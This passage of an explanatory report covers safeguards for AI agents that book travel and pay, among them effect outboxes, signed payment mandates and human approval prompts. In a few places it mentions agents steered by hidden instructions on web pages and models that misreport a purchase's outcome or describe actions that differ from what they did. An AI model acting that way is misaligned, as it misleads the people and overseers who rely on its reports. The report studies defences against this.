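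The saving is probably smaller for bookings. The 17 lines describe a tool's effects but don't include code to cancel them, which took about 30 lines per tool in the researchers' saga. A refundable flight might need both, for a total of nearly 50 lines. An email tool benefits most because it has nothing to cancel.

Atomix stood out less in a test of recovery from technical faults. The test used the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and attempted 30 tasks with each method. The researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, to stress the methods rather than imitate normal conditions. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicate or unresolved effects.

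Atomix achieved this in 17 of the 30 tasks (57%) and checkpoint replay in 16 (53%), while the other methods managed between 0% and 7%. In a larger comparison, with a 10% fault rate and 114 runs per method, Atomix reached 59% and checkpoint replay 54%. Neither difference is large enough to show which of the two is better. Both had succeeded in six of ten tasks without faults, so the agent itself probably caused many of the remaining failures.

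Atomix therefore has little advantage over checkpoint replay for an agent that only needs to recover from faults. The two differ when a task includes an irreversible action, because replaying the steps can send an email that should never have gone out.

### Cordon's outbox and its narrow approvals

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon mainly to catch harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps. In their example, an agent investigates a computer outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Reading the logs and informing the team are each reasonable, but together they could publish the key. A filter that searches the message for the key might miss it if the summary has changed the key's form.

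Cordon therefore records which earlier results each new result uses. If the developer had marked passport numbers as private, Cordon could connect the output of `get_passport` to an email that used it, and stop the email if the recipient wasn't allowed to receive that data.

Cordon holds back effects in two ways. Changes to local files go into a *shadow copy*, which the agent can read and edit while the real files stay the same. If the task passes its checks, Cordon applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it deletes the copy. Actions that affect the outside world go into an *effect outbox*, where they wait for release. Each entry contains the recipient, the content, the earlier results it is based on, the state of any approval and an idempotency key.

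An approval in Cordon applies to one action, one recipient and one period of time. If the traveller allows the agent to send an email to the host until 6 p.m., the agent can't use that approval to write to the host's colleague or to send another email the next day. This is narrower than the saved approvals in ChatGPT's developer mode, which cover a tool for the rest of a conversation. Cordon also provides most of what `draft_message` and `send_message` offered, without asking the email supplier to build two tools. The outbox already has the finished text, so the traveller can review exactly what will be sent.

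Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. The researchers also built adapters based on existing defences, such as checks on prompts, restrictions on commands and filters on outgoing text. These prevented the harm in 14 cases, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 workflows before it took effect.

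In one case, a cleanup command would have deleted many files, all inside a folder that the agent had permission to change, so a defence based on folder permissions could let it through. Cordon first ran the command on the shadow copy, counted the deletions and rejected them because they exceeded a limit.

Some caution about the perfect score is warranted because the same researchers built Cordon, the test cases and the versions of the rival defences. They created the cases by combining nine types of defence with five types of risk, so the cases are closely related. The risks were two kinds of changes to sensitive files, two kinds of leaks of secret information, and mass deletions. Cordon's rules target these sorts of problems, and none of them is an unwanted purchase. The test is good evidence that Cordon can enforce its rules across several steps, but weak evidence about how it would handle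 booking a trip.

The researchers also measured how approvals affected the time the workflows took:

| Setting | Average time per workflow | Approval events across 45 workflows | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 0 | 162 |
| Cordon, approving every request | 31.4 seconds | 45 | 119 |
| Cordon, rejecting risky requests | 23.6 seconds | 36 | 125 |
| Cordon, with mixed answers | 31.1 seconds | 40 | 127 |

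Cordon asked for approval about once per workflow, which would be manageable for most people. It added less than six seconds on average, even when every request was approved. However, the answers came from preset policies, not from people reading the requests. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon was 25% to 28% faster than the unprotected agent, not counting the time spent waiting for approval. That implies a wait of about 12 seconds per workflow when every request was approved. A traveller comparing cancellation terms could easily take several minutes.

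The speed gain would probably not carry over to shopping either. Much of it came from stopping risky workflows before the agent made more calls to the model, whereas an ordinary purchase has to run to the end.

These figures also can't show how often Cordon would interrupt someone whose agent was behaving normally, because every workflow in the table contained a risk. The researchers did run Cordon on ordinary tasks. It scored 90% on τ-bench, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both scored 100% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But the researchers measured task success, not the number of approvals, so a runtime that asked for approval of every harmless email could have achieved the same scores.

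### When the supplier does everything inside one call

Both systems work at the point where the runtime calls a tool. With `book_trip`, the runtime handles only one request and one reply. Between them, the travel company's server buys the flight, books the hotel and emails the host. By the time the runtime gets the reply, the traveller has paid and the host may have read the email, so it is too late to hold back these effects.

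The runtime could put the whole `book_trip` call in an outbox, but that would only delay the approval. The traveller would still have to decide without seeing the price or the text of the email, because the tool produces both only after the runtime releases the call.

Trofimov and Novikov describe the problem in general terms. A call such as `book_flight` is a single step to the caller, but the supplier carries it out as a workflow whose steps the caller can't see. Some of those steps may be calls to other companies, which can also have hidden steps.

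Atomix's guarantee doesn't cover these hidden steps, because it applies only to calls that go through an adapter that has classified the effect before it happens. If the supplier acts first, Atomix can at best report what was left behind. For `book_trip`, the adapter's author would have to choose one label for the whole call. The email would go out immediately if that label were "reversible", and even the flight search would be delayed if it were "irreversible".

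If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon treats this as a breach of its boundary. It either rejects the call or records the breach and keeps what information it can for a later investigation. Rejecting the call protects the traveller but makes `book_trip` unusable. Recording the breach may help the traveller dispute a charge but doesn't prevent the charge.

A third runtime, *L3M* (2026), classifies each tool by its hardest-to-undo effect, from "jail" for tools that only read to "wild" for tools with irreversible effects. All of `book_trip` would be "wild" because of the email, even though the traveller can cancel the flight and the hotel. This is sensible, and better than labelling the tool by its average step, but the traveller still has to make one decision about the whole trip.

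Hidden steps are especially troublesome when a reply gets lost. Suppose `book_trip` times out. It may have bought nothing, only the flight, or the whole trip. Trofimov and Novikov work through what the runtime can do:

- If it repeats the call, it may buy a second trip.
- If it assumes that the call succeeded, the traveller may arrive without a hotel room.
- If it requests a refund, it may ask for money back on a purchase that never happened.
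- If it abandons the trip without cancelling anything, the traveller may be left with an unwanted flight.

Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the trip unsettled. Only the supplier can resolve this, by accepting an idempotency key, offering a way to look up the result, or providing a lasting record of it. The researchers derive this limit from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work, but the reasoning is hard to fault because the runtime can't learn what happened on someone else's server unless that server provides the information.

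### Releasing effects at several companies

Splitting `book_trip` into separate tools would reveal its steps, but the runtime would still have to deal with several companies at once. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. The software detects that they exceed the budget only after both bookings succeed. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 even though no tool malfunctioned.

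An outbox could prevent this if the prices were known before the purchases. The runtime would add €900 and €700 and, because the total was too high, release neither request. Trofimov and Novikov likewise say that a runtime can check a limit in advance only if it can observe the relevant values without causing an effect. A quote meets this condition, so the supplier has to provide one after all.

Even if the total is within budget, the runtime has to release the requests one at a time, so it can't guarantee both bookings without holds or similar promises from the sellers. If the second request keeps failing, Atomix records what went through. Cordon keeps a similar record, and after a crash it doesn't resend a request that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that resending is safe. With either system, a person may have to sort out the rest.

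Trofimov and Novikov compared six research systems, including Atomix and Cordon, against eight ways an agent's outside effects can go wrong. They relied on the designers' claims about each system and found that none covered all eight. No system could control how outsiders react to an effect they have already seen, such as the email to the host.

Holding back effects in the runtime is therefore most useful when each tool already does one thing. It can add a reliable pause to an ordinary `send_email` tool from any supplier, but not to the email step inside `book_trip`.

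### Approvals from nested agents and tools

A runtime can detect the inner steps of one kind of bundled tool, an agent that runs in the same framework as the main agent. For example, a developer might build `book_trip` as a second agent with its own tools for paying and sending messages. The framework can then pause when the second agent calls those tools.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents already does this. OpenAI says that if a payment tool inside the nested agent needs approval, the request appears on the outermost run. The application can show it to the traveller and then resume the original run from where it stopped. It can also save the paused run in a database, which helps if a manager won't answer until the next day.

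Some of the toolkit's options could weaken these approvals. A developer can offer an "always approve" choice that covers the same tool for the rest of the run, even after the application saves and reloads the run. If one payment tool handles both bookings, a traveller who chooses this for the $420 flight also approves the hotel, whatever it costs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, one approval can cover a series of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. The traveller needs to see the whole series, because the last click may buy the ticket.

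Another risk is that the application can resume the run when two approvals are pending and the traveller has answered only one. The approved call can then go ahead while the other waits. The application could buy the flight before the traveller has rejected the hotel, so it should collect both answers before it resumes.

LangChain can also pause nested agents before or during a tool call. By default, it groups all the calls needing approval from one model turn into a single request, and the reviewer answers them in order. A newer mode creates a separate request for each call as it starts. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. Separate requests are clearer for unrelated actions, but if a traveller wants both the flight and the hotel or neither, it would be better to show them together.

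Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes several other places to pause. An application can pause a long-running workflow, answer a question from a tool supplier's server, or ask for approval before code written by the model uses an outside service.

These features work only if the framework runs the inner steps or the supplier sends a question out. If the travel company runs its booking agent on its own server and offers it as an ordinary tool, the traveller's runtime can't detect the pauses inside it. The company might ask one of its own employees to approve the payment, or have its software approve it automatically, and the traveller would see only the finished booking. To let the traveller decide, the company would have to forward the question through elicitation or a link to an approval page.

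## One signed approval for the whole purchase

When a travel company runs its booking steps on its own server, they aren't visible to the traveller's runtime. The companies that handle the money also can't see the conversation in which the traveller agreed to buy. A mandate is a signed record of that agreement, and the agent passes it on with the payment.

Buying a $420 flight can involve the airline, the company that stores the traveller's card, the card network and the airline's payment processor. With a mandate, the traveller approves once and each company checks the purchase against that approval. Without one, the traveller would have to approve the same purchase four times, or the companies would have to trust the agent's claim that the traveller had approved it.

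The signed approval relies on a *digital signature*, a code that software computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the document. `confirm_trip` also required proof of approval, but only the travel company checked it.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) because existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The rules are in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, and AP2's *Flow Examples* shows how they apply to a purchase. If the traveller is present, the steps for a flight are as follows:

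1. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline returns a signed checkout containing the details of the order.
2. The agent selects a payment method from those held by the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the traveller is buying. The *payment mandate* covers the amount, the recipient and the card.
4. A *trusted surface*, such as a screen in a banking app, displays the mandates. It confirms the traveller's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates once the traveller consents.
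5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token. The card network may check it too.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with the current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
8. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

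AP2 bars language models from running any part of the trusted surface or handling its communications. The airline, the credential provider and the processor may use models elsewhere, but their checks must run in ordinary code. AP2 has these rules because it treats any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker. The agent drafts the mandates and carries them between companies, so it has several chances to alter them.

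Both mandates contain a *hash* of the airline's signed checkout, a short code computed from its contents. An agent therefore can't use the payment approval for one order to pay for another. The hash also protects the traveller's privacy, because the payment mandate doesn't need to list the items. AP2 requires a type of signature that gives even identical orders different hashes. Otherwise, someone could collect the hashes of a shop's common orders and use them to look up what a customer had bought.

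Each company checks a different part of the purchase:

| Company | What it checks | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | The checkout mandate is genuine, its hash matches the airline's checkout, and the order meets any limits on items or sellers | A different flight, fare or set of terms |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The payment mandate is genuine and meets any limits on the payment | Too large a payment, or one to the wrong company |
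| Payment processor | The token was issued for this checkout | A token from another purchase |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to establish trust in the signature. In the first, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the other companies trust that issuer to vouch for the trusted surface. In the second, the company behind the agent shows the user the details and then signs the mandate with its own key. The second way is simpler, but the airline has to trust the agent's company to report honestly whether the traveller agreed. AP2 requires that company to keep the key away from the agent. AP2 also allows one company to play all five roles in a purchase, in which case the checks are no longer independent.

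Mandates add less when the traveller is present. According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout, in which the merchant and the trusted surface communicate directly, can often do the same job. Mandates are more useful when the agent has to carry the approval between companies. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for instance, the agent normally has to hand the buyer over to a checkout screen, but this isn't required if both sides support AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's full checkout and signature, so the buyer's signature also covers what the seller offered.

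AP2 may still change. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure sign-in, confirmed that Google had donated the protocol to it (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). The alliance is basing new payment specifications on contributions from Google and Mastercard.

### A closed mandate for the $420 flight

A *closed* mandate authorises one exact purchase. For the invented flight, the trusted surface would sign these two records:

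| Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|
| Flight: Thursday, 9 a.m., one passenger | Recipient: the airline |
| Total: $420 | Amount: $420 |
| Terms: cancelling costs $200 after ticketing | Card: ending in 1234 |
| Hash of the airline's checkout: 7be2d4 | Hash of the airline's checkout: 7be2d4 |
| Expires: 3:30 p.m. today | Expires: 3:30 p.m. today |

As with a quote, if the fare rises to $455, the new checkout has a different hash, so the airline must reject the old mandate and the agent has to ask for approval again. The same happens if the departure time or cancellation fee changes.

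The traveller's signature protects only what the airline includes in its checkout. AP2 doesn't prescribe the contents, although the sample order in its *Checkout Mandate* includes a returns policy. If an airline left out its cancellation fee, the signature wouldn't cover it.

### An open mandate for an absent traveller

An *open* mandate lets the agent buy within set limits while the user is away. In AP2's example, a mandate that lasts an hour allows an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a named shop for up to $200. The agent buys them for $199.

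For the flight, the traveller might sign an open mandate with these limits:

- Items: one ticket for either the 9 a.m. or the 11 a.m. flight on Thursday
- Seller: this airline only
- Price: no more than $450
- Card: ending in 1234
- Expires: 6 p.m. today

The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that other software can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable ticket, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and sends both mandates to the companies that need to check them. The two types of mandate respond differently to changes:

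| What changes | Closed mandate for $420 | Open mandate for up to $450 |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $440 | Rejected | Accepted |
| The fare rises to $455 | Rejected | Rejected |
| The agent picks a 6 a.m. flight for $420 | Rejected | Rejected, because it isn't on the list |
| The agent adds a checked bag for $25 | Rejected | Rejected, because the bag isn't on the list |
| The cancellation fee rises to $300 | Rejected, if the fee is in the checkout | Accepted |
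| The request arrives after the mandate expires | Rejected | Rejected |

The agent can't add the bag even though the $445 total is within the limit. AP2 requires every item in the basket to match an entry in the mandate, and every entry to have a matching item. If the mandate lists one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, the agent can't buy both pairs of shoes, and it can't buy only the socks.

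The higher cancellation fee isn't blocked because AP2 has no standard limit for it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on things such as the amount, the recipient, the card and the payment date. Developers can create others, such as "cancelling must cost $200 or less", but a company must reject a mandate containing a limit that its software doesn't recognise. The company can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent can then ask the traveller to approve the exact purchase. This is safe, but the traveller may miss the fare if they are asleep when the agent asks.

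Listing acceptable flights could also be awkward because a flight offer may get a new identifier with each search, while a pair of shoes usually keeps the same product number. The airline would need to give the flight an identifier that stays the same after the traveller signs.

The documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, so $450 should be 45000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent's software and the credential provider's software interpreted the number differently, the limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

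An open mandate could also let the agent buy twice. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells agents not to sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate unless they have a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. The agent's software has to protect these receipts from the language model, which might otherwise report a successful purchase as a failure. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A cautious credential provider would reject them anyway, since it receives the payment mandate for each attempt.

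### Payment tokens with a spending cap

The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a simpler safeguard, a single-use payment token that the agent's platform requests before completing a checkout. The platform must state the maximum amount, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session and the expiry time, according to Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP*.

For the $420 flight, the platform could request a token capped at $420 that works only with this airline and expires at 3:30 p.m. If the fare rose to $455, the token wouldn't cover it. Adyen also returns an error if the price changes just before completion, and tells developers to fetch the session again and ask the shopper to confirm the new total.

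The token is tied to the session but not to its contents. If the agent replaced the 9 a.m. flight with a 6 a.m. flight at the same price in the same session, the token could still pay for it. An AP2 closed mandate would stop this because the hash would change. The agent's platform also sets the cap, and the request has no field for the shopper's signature. A capped token therefore limits how much a mistaken or dishonest agent can spend but doesn't prove what the shopper approved.

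### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's system records the customer's instructions as an *intent*, which includes the items, the merchant, the total and the delivery address. The agent registers the intent with Mastercard and receives tokenised card details. It sends the intent to the merchant at checkout.

Mastercard's checks are looser than AP2's. Its guide for merchants, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, tells them to reject an order if the total is too high or the merchant is wrong, but only to flag it for review if the items, quantities, address or delivery time differ. When the customer is present, merchants should also check that the basket matches the intent exactly. The flags therefore matter most for purchases the customer authorised in advance, where a merchant could accept an order for a 6 a.m. flight in place of the 9 a.m. one.

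In March 2026, Mastercard and Google released *Verifiable Intent*, which adds signatures to these records. Merchants and banks can use the signatures to check that nobody has altered the intent since the customer authorised it, and each sees only the details it needs. The system works with AP2 and other protocols. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says it complements AP2, which standardises how a user grants permission, by standardising how others verify that permission as evidence.

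Mastercard's intent includes a field in which the agent summarises the customer's instructions. If the customer asked for a refundable ticket and the summary left that out, the signed intent would contain the same mistake.

### The Travelport booking

Travelport, Booked AI, Mastercard and the payments company Basis Theory have used an AI agent to complete a live flight booking. The Paypers reports that Booked AI's agent found a current offer from a major international airline through Travelport's system. The customer confirmed the flight and the fare in the conversation, and the agent then paid with a token. Basis Theory stored the card number, which the agent never saw. The airline took the payment and issued the ticket.

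The customer approved a specific booking and amount before the agent paid, and Verifiable Intent linked this approval to the transaction. The payment would have stopped if the details hadn't matched, and another purchase would have needed a new approval. Mennan Yelkenci, Booked AI's chief executive, said the customer approves once and the payment is checked against that approval. Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, said the booking showed that airlines can sell through agents without giving up control of the sale or the payment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Agent AI w roli sprzedawcy biletów lotniczych. Klient tylko akceptuje wybrany lot*.

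The booking is good evidence that a signed approval can work with existing airline and card systems. But it was a single successful purchase, so it shows little about how reliably those systems would catch a mismatch. It also matters whether the customer confirmed in the conversation by pressing a button on a panel that ordinary software displays or by replying "yes" to text written by the model, because only the panel could qualify as a trusted surface under AP2.

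### Dynamic linking in EU law

Since September 2019, the EU has required banks and other payment providers to link a customer's approval of an online payment to the payment's details. This rule, known as *dynamic linking*, is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. When a customer authenticates a payment, the provider must tell them the amount and the recipient. Authentication produces a code specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The provider must also protect these details from tampering, including when it displays them.

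Article 5 allows one code to cover a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the named recipients. A traveller could therefore approve payments to an airline and a hotel with one code. For a card payment where the merchant first sets money aside, the code must match the amount the customer agreed to set aside.

The precedent has limits. Dynamic linking doesn't cover the items, so a code for a €420 payment to an airline would work for either a Thursday or a Friday flight. Some payments are also exempt from the authentication rules, including many online payments of up to €30. It is unclear how an open mandate would fit the rules, because the customer signs it before there is an exact amount.

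The rule remains in force while the EU replaces the directive behind it. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will apply only after a transition period. The European Commission's original proposal for the regulation kept dynamic linking.

### What the signature doesn't cover

A signature can prove that the traveller approved a flight, but not that the flight was a good choice. Suppose the agent overlooks a similar flight for $310 and proposes one for $420. The trusted surface displays the $420 flight accurately, the traveller signs, and every company's check passes. The traveller never sees the cheaper flight because the surface displays only what the agent selected.

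An open mandate gives the agent more room for bad choices. With a $450 limit, it could buy an overpriced ticket for $449 without breaking any rule. Mastercard suggests that merchants can use intent records to detect a manipulated agent, for example one misled by hidden instructions on a web page. This works if the agent exceeds its limits, but not if the attacker steers it towards a more expensive flight that the limits still allow.

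AP2's two mandates also cover only the purchase, so the traveller still has to approve the email to the host separately. AP2's designers suggest that the same method could apply to other actions, and developers can define new types of mandate. But for this to work with email, the mail service would have to refuse any message without a valid mandate.

AP2 has a similar gap when an agent reads personal data. According to AP2's *Privacy and Security*, the protocol divides the work so that the shopping agent doesn't handle card details or other sensitive personal information. But AP2 can't stop the agent from calling `get_passport` before any mandate exists.

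Buying from several merchants takes more than one mandate. If the airline and the hotel sell separately, the agent can't split one open checkout mandate between them, partly because this could lead to duplicate orders. AP2 lets the agent request several mandates at once, so the traveller can review the flight and the hotel together and consent once. But signing the mandates doesn't reserve the room, so the traveller could still end up with only a flight.

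An AP2 mandate can include a total budget, but that doesn't solve this either. In Trofimov and Novikov's example of the €900 flight and the €700 hotel, a credential provider that tracked the €1,500 limit would refuse the second payment, leaving the traveller with a non-refundable flight and no hotel.

### Using mandates in a dispute

According to Kaushik, companies and regulators need to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Mandates and receipts can provide much of this information. Under AP2, an investigator first checks the signatures, then recalculates the hash from the merchant's checkout and confirms that both mandates match it. Each receipt must also match its mandate.

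A closed mandate for $420 would be strong evidence for the traveller if the airline charged $455. But if the traveller had asked for Thursday and then signed for Friday without noticing, the mandate would help the airline. With an open mandate, the investigator can show that the agent stayed within the limits, but the traveller may still feel it chose badly.

The evidence may be hard to assemble. The credential provider has the payment mandate, which shows the amount and the recipient, but the agent or the airline has the checkout mandate, which shows the flight details. AP2 has no automated way to retrieve the checkout mandate and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep it. The airline and the agent's company should therefore both keep a copy until the dispute period ends.

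A valid signature also doesn't conclusively prove consent. Someone might have stolen the traveller's phone, or a fault might have made the trusted surface display the wrong price. Under Article 72 of the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a record that someone used a customer's card or banking app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

Insurance may be more useful than better signatures when the agent makes a bad choice. American Express has introduced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible cardholders for losses caused by an AI agent's errors, according to Mastercard's guide. The agent must be registered with American Express.

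## Whether people catch errors when asked at each step

If a traveller asks for a Thursday flight and approves a Friday one without noticing, a signed mandate can't help. Advocates of several approvals expect people to notice more mistakes when each question is short, while advocates of a single approval expect people to stop reading if the software keeps asking.

Both groups have some evidence. People who check an agent's work step by step catch some errors but miss many, and they seem to miss more after dozens of prompts.

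### Checking an agent's work step by step

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested step-by-step checking on everyday tasks, including bookings and payments. The 248 participants worked with an agent running on GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the researchers simulated every transaction. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some checked each action before it ran, some did both and some did neither. Those who checked actions could accept each one, give feedback or specify a different action.

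The table shows how often the result was correct when participants couldn't edit the plan:

| Task | No checking | Checking each action |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% |
| Set and change an alarm | 95% | 89% |
| Book a return flight | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% |
| Average | 54% | 53% |

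Checking clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some participants noticed and corrected it, but 77% of the trips were still wrong.

The currency task failed for a different reason. The agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one, and participants who checked each action had no way to add the other. Similarly, if an agent leaves the hotel out of a trip, the traveller never gets a prompt about it. A single page listing the whole trip would at least give them a chance to notice the gap.

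The fall from 98% to 91% for the flight could be chance, but the three plans that were already perfect did get worse on average when participants edited them. Checking each action took more effort and lowered people's confidence, without making them better at telling correct results from wrong ones. Of the 124 people who checked actions, 114 changed at least one, so most weren't simply clicking through.

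Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found more support for frequent checks. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. In some tasks, the agent paused for checks at points the researchers had calculated from its error rate and the time needed to find and fix a mistake. In others, participants checked only at the end.

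With pauses, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred working with them. Each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. Pausing shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's error came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

This is good evidence that short checks are quicker, but the experiment did not measure how many errors people missed. Participants also had good reason to look carefully, because six of their seven tasks contained a mistake. The researchers assumed that the shopping agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight steps without an error only about a third of the time. Frequent pauses make sense with an agent like that, but are harder to justify with one that gets 98 trips out of 100 right.

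### What an acceptance rate can't show

Arguments against frequent prompts often start with usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, it asked users by default before running commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

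A high acceptance rate doesn't prove this, because most requests may be safe to approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects all 20, plus ten harmless ones, would have the same 97% acceptance rate as a careless reviewer who approves all 20 and rejects 30 harmless ones. Anthropic accepts that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved.

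Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, and rejecting one can be a normal way to ask for a revision, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean that people read plans more carefully.

Many users turn off approval prompts, which then can't catch errors. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

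### Planted errors in coding and banking

Researchers can measure attention directly by planting an error, because they then know which request should be rejected. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

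Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation*, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly, would produce such a drop. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, habituation would explain only part of the drop.

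Fewer prompts would probably not be enough, because testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands before many prompts had built up.

Travellers may do better than these testers, because a wrong date is easier to recognise than a dangerous command and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

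Bank customers' task is closer to the traveller's because they have to compare payment details with what they intended. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) had people use a simulated bank that confirmed each transfer by texting them a code and the recipient's account number. The researchers sometimes altered the account number to simulate an attack. According to Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security*, 21% of these attacks succeeded when at least five digits were different, and 61% succeeded when only one was. The confirmation step was the same in both cases, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference.

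In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and displayed the false details on the confirmation page. Most participants didn't verify their payments at all. Many of those who did compared the details with the false ones on the screen instead of the original invoice. Two payments are too few to tire participants, but they used the same confirmation method as at their own bank and may have followed existing habits.

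Extra messages can even reassure people who are making a mistake. *Digital payment transactions*, from heise online, reports on a German survey in which only 16% of scam victims said they had recognised the scam after a warning from their bank. Many took the warning as confirmation that they were doing the right thing. The 16% figure covers only victims, so it leaves out anyone who avoided a scam because of a warning.

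### What the prompt contains

These results suggest that the content of a prompt can matter at least as much as the number of prompts. A traveller can catch a wrong date only by comparing the quote with what they wanted. The approval page should therefore show both, as in "You asked for Thursday. This flight leaves on Friday." The requested day has to come from the traveller's own request, because an agent that misunderstood the request would repeat its mistake in a summary.

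The details a person is asked to approve should come from the seller. In a pilot study with eight people, Zhou and colleagues found that agents' descriptions often didn't match their actions. One agent reported that it had clicked 4 July, while the screen showed 9 July. A person who approved that description would have approved the wrong date, however many times the software asked.

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) makes a similar argument about cryptocurrency wallets, where users sign transactions they may not understand. It treats a clear explanation as a security measure as well as a convenience.

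Software can also do some of the comparing. If the traveller chose Thursday from a calendar, ordinary code can block a Friday flight or highlight the difference. The traveller can then concentrate on questions that code can't answer, such as whether a $200 cancellation fee is acceptable.

### One page or three prompts

Suppose the travel company looks up the cancellation terms separately, so they arrive after the fare. The company could wait and show everything on one page, or ask about each part of the trip as soon as its details are available.

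| What the traveller checks | One page | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prices: $420 for the flight and $300 for the hotel | Just before payment | As soon as the search finishes |
| Cancellation fees: $200 and $50 | Beside the prices | After accepting the prices, but before payment |
| Email to the host | A draft based on the quote | The final text, after both bookings exist |
| Whether anything is missing | The whole trip is in one list | Nothing appears for a forgotten item |

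Three prompts would let the traveller reject a Friday flight before the agent did any more work. But the traveller should see prices and cancellation fees together. A traveller might prefer a $455 flight with free cancellation to a $420 flight with a $200 cancellation fee, and that choice is harder to make after accepting the $420 fare.

The final email has to come after the bookings, so two prompts are probably best for this trip, one before `confirm_trip` and another before `send_message`.

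None of the experiments above compares a single approval page with three separate prompts. He et al. compared checking each action with not checking. Zhou et al. compared checks during a task with a check after the agent had finished, which for a purchase would usually mean after payment. A single approval page comes before payment, so neither result shows how well it would work.

### When another prompt is worth the time

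These invented numbers illustrate how much better the prompts would have to work. Suppose 2% of trips contain an error, an uncaught error costs $200, and extra prompts raise the share of errors that travellers catch from 50% to 70%.

**value per trip = error rate × loss × increase in detection**

This gives 0.02 × $200 × 0.20 = $0.80. For a traveller who values their time at $30 an hour, the prompts are worthwhile only if they add less than 96 seconds. That is probably enough for two short questions, but not if the traveller has to stop what they are doing and find their place again.

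The answer changes with the size of the loss:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Value of the prompts per purchase | Added time that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $4.30, a small shop order | $0.02 | 2 seconds |
| $200, the flight's cancellation fee | $0.80 | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| $720, the whole trip | $2.88 | About 6 minutes |
| $5,000, an expensive holiday | $20.00 | 40 minutes |

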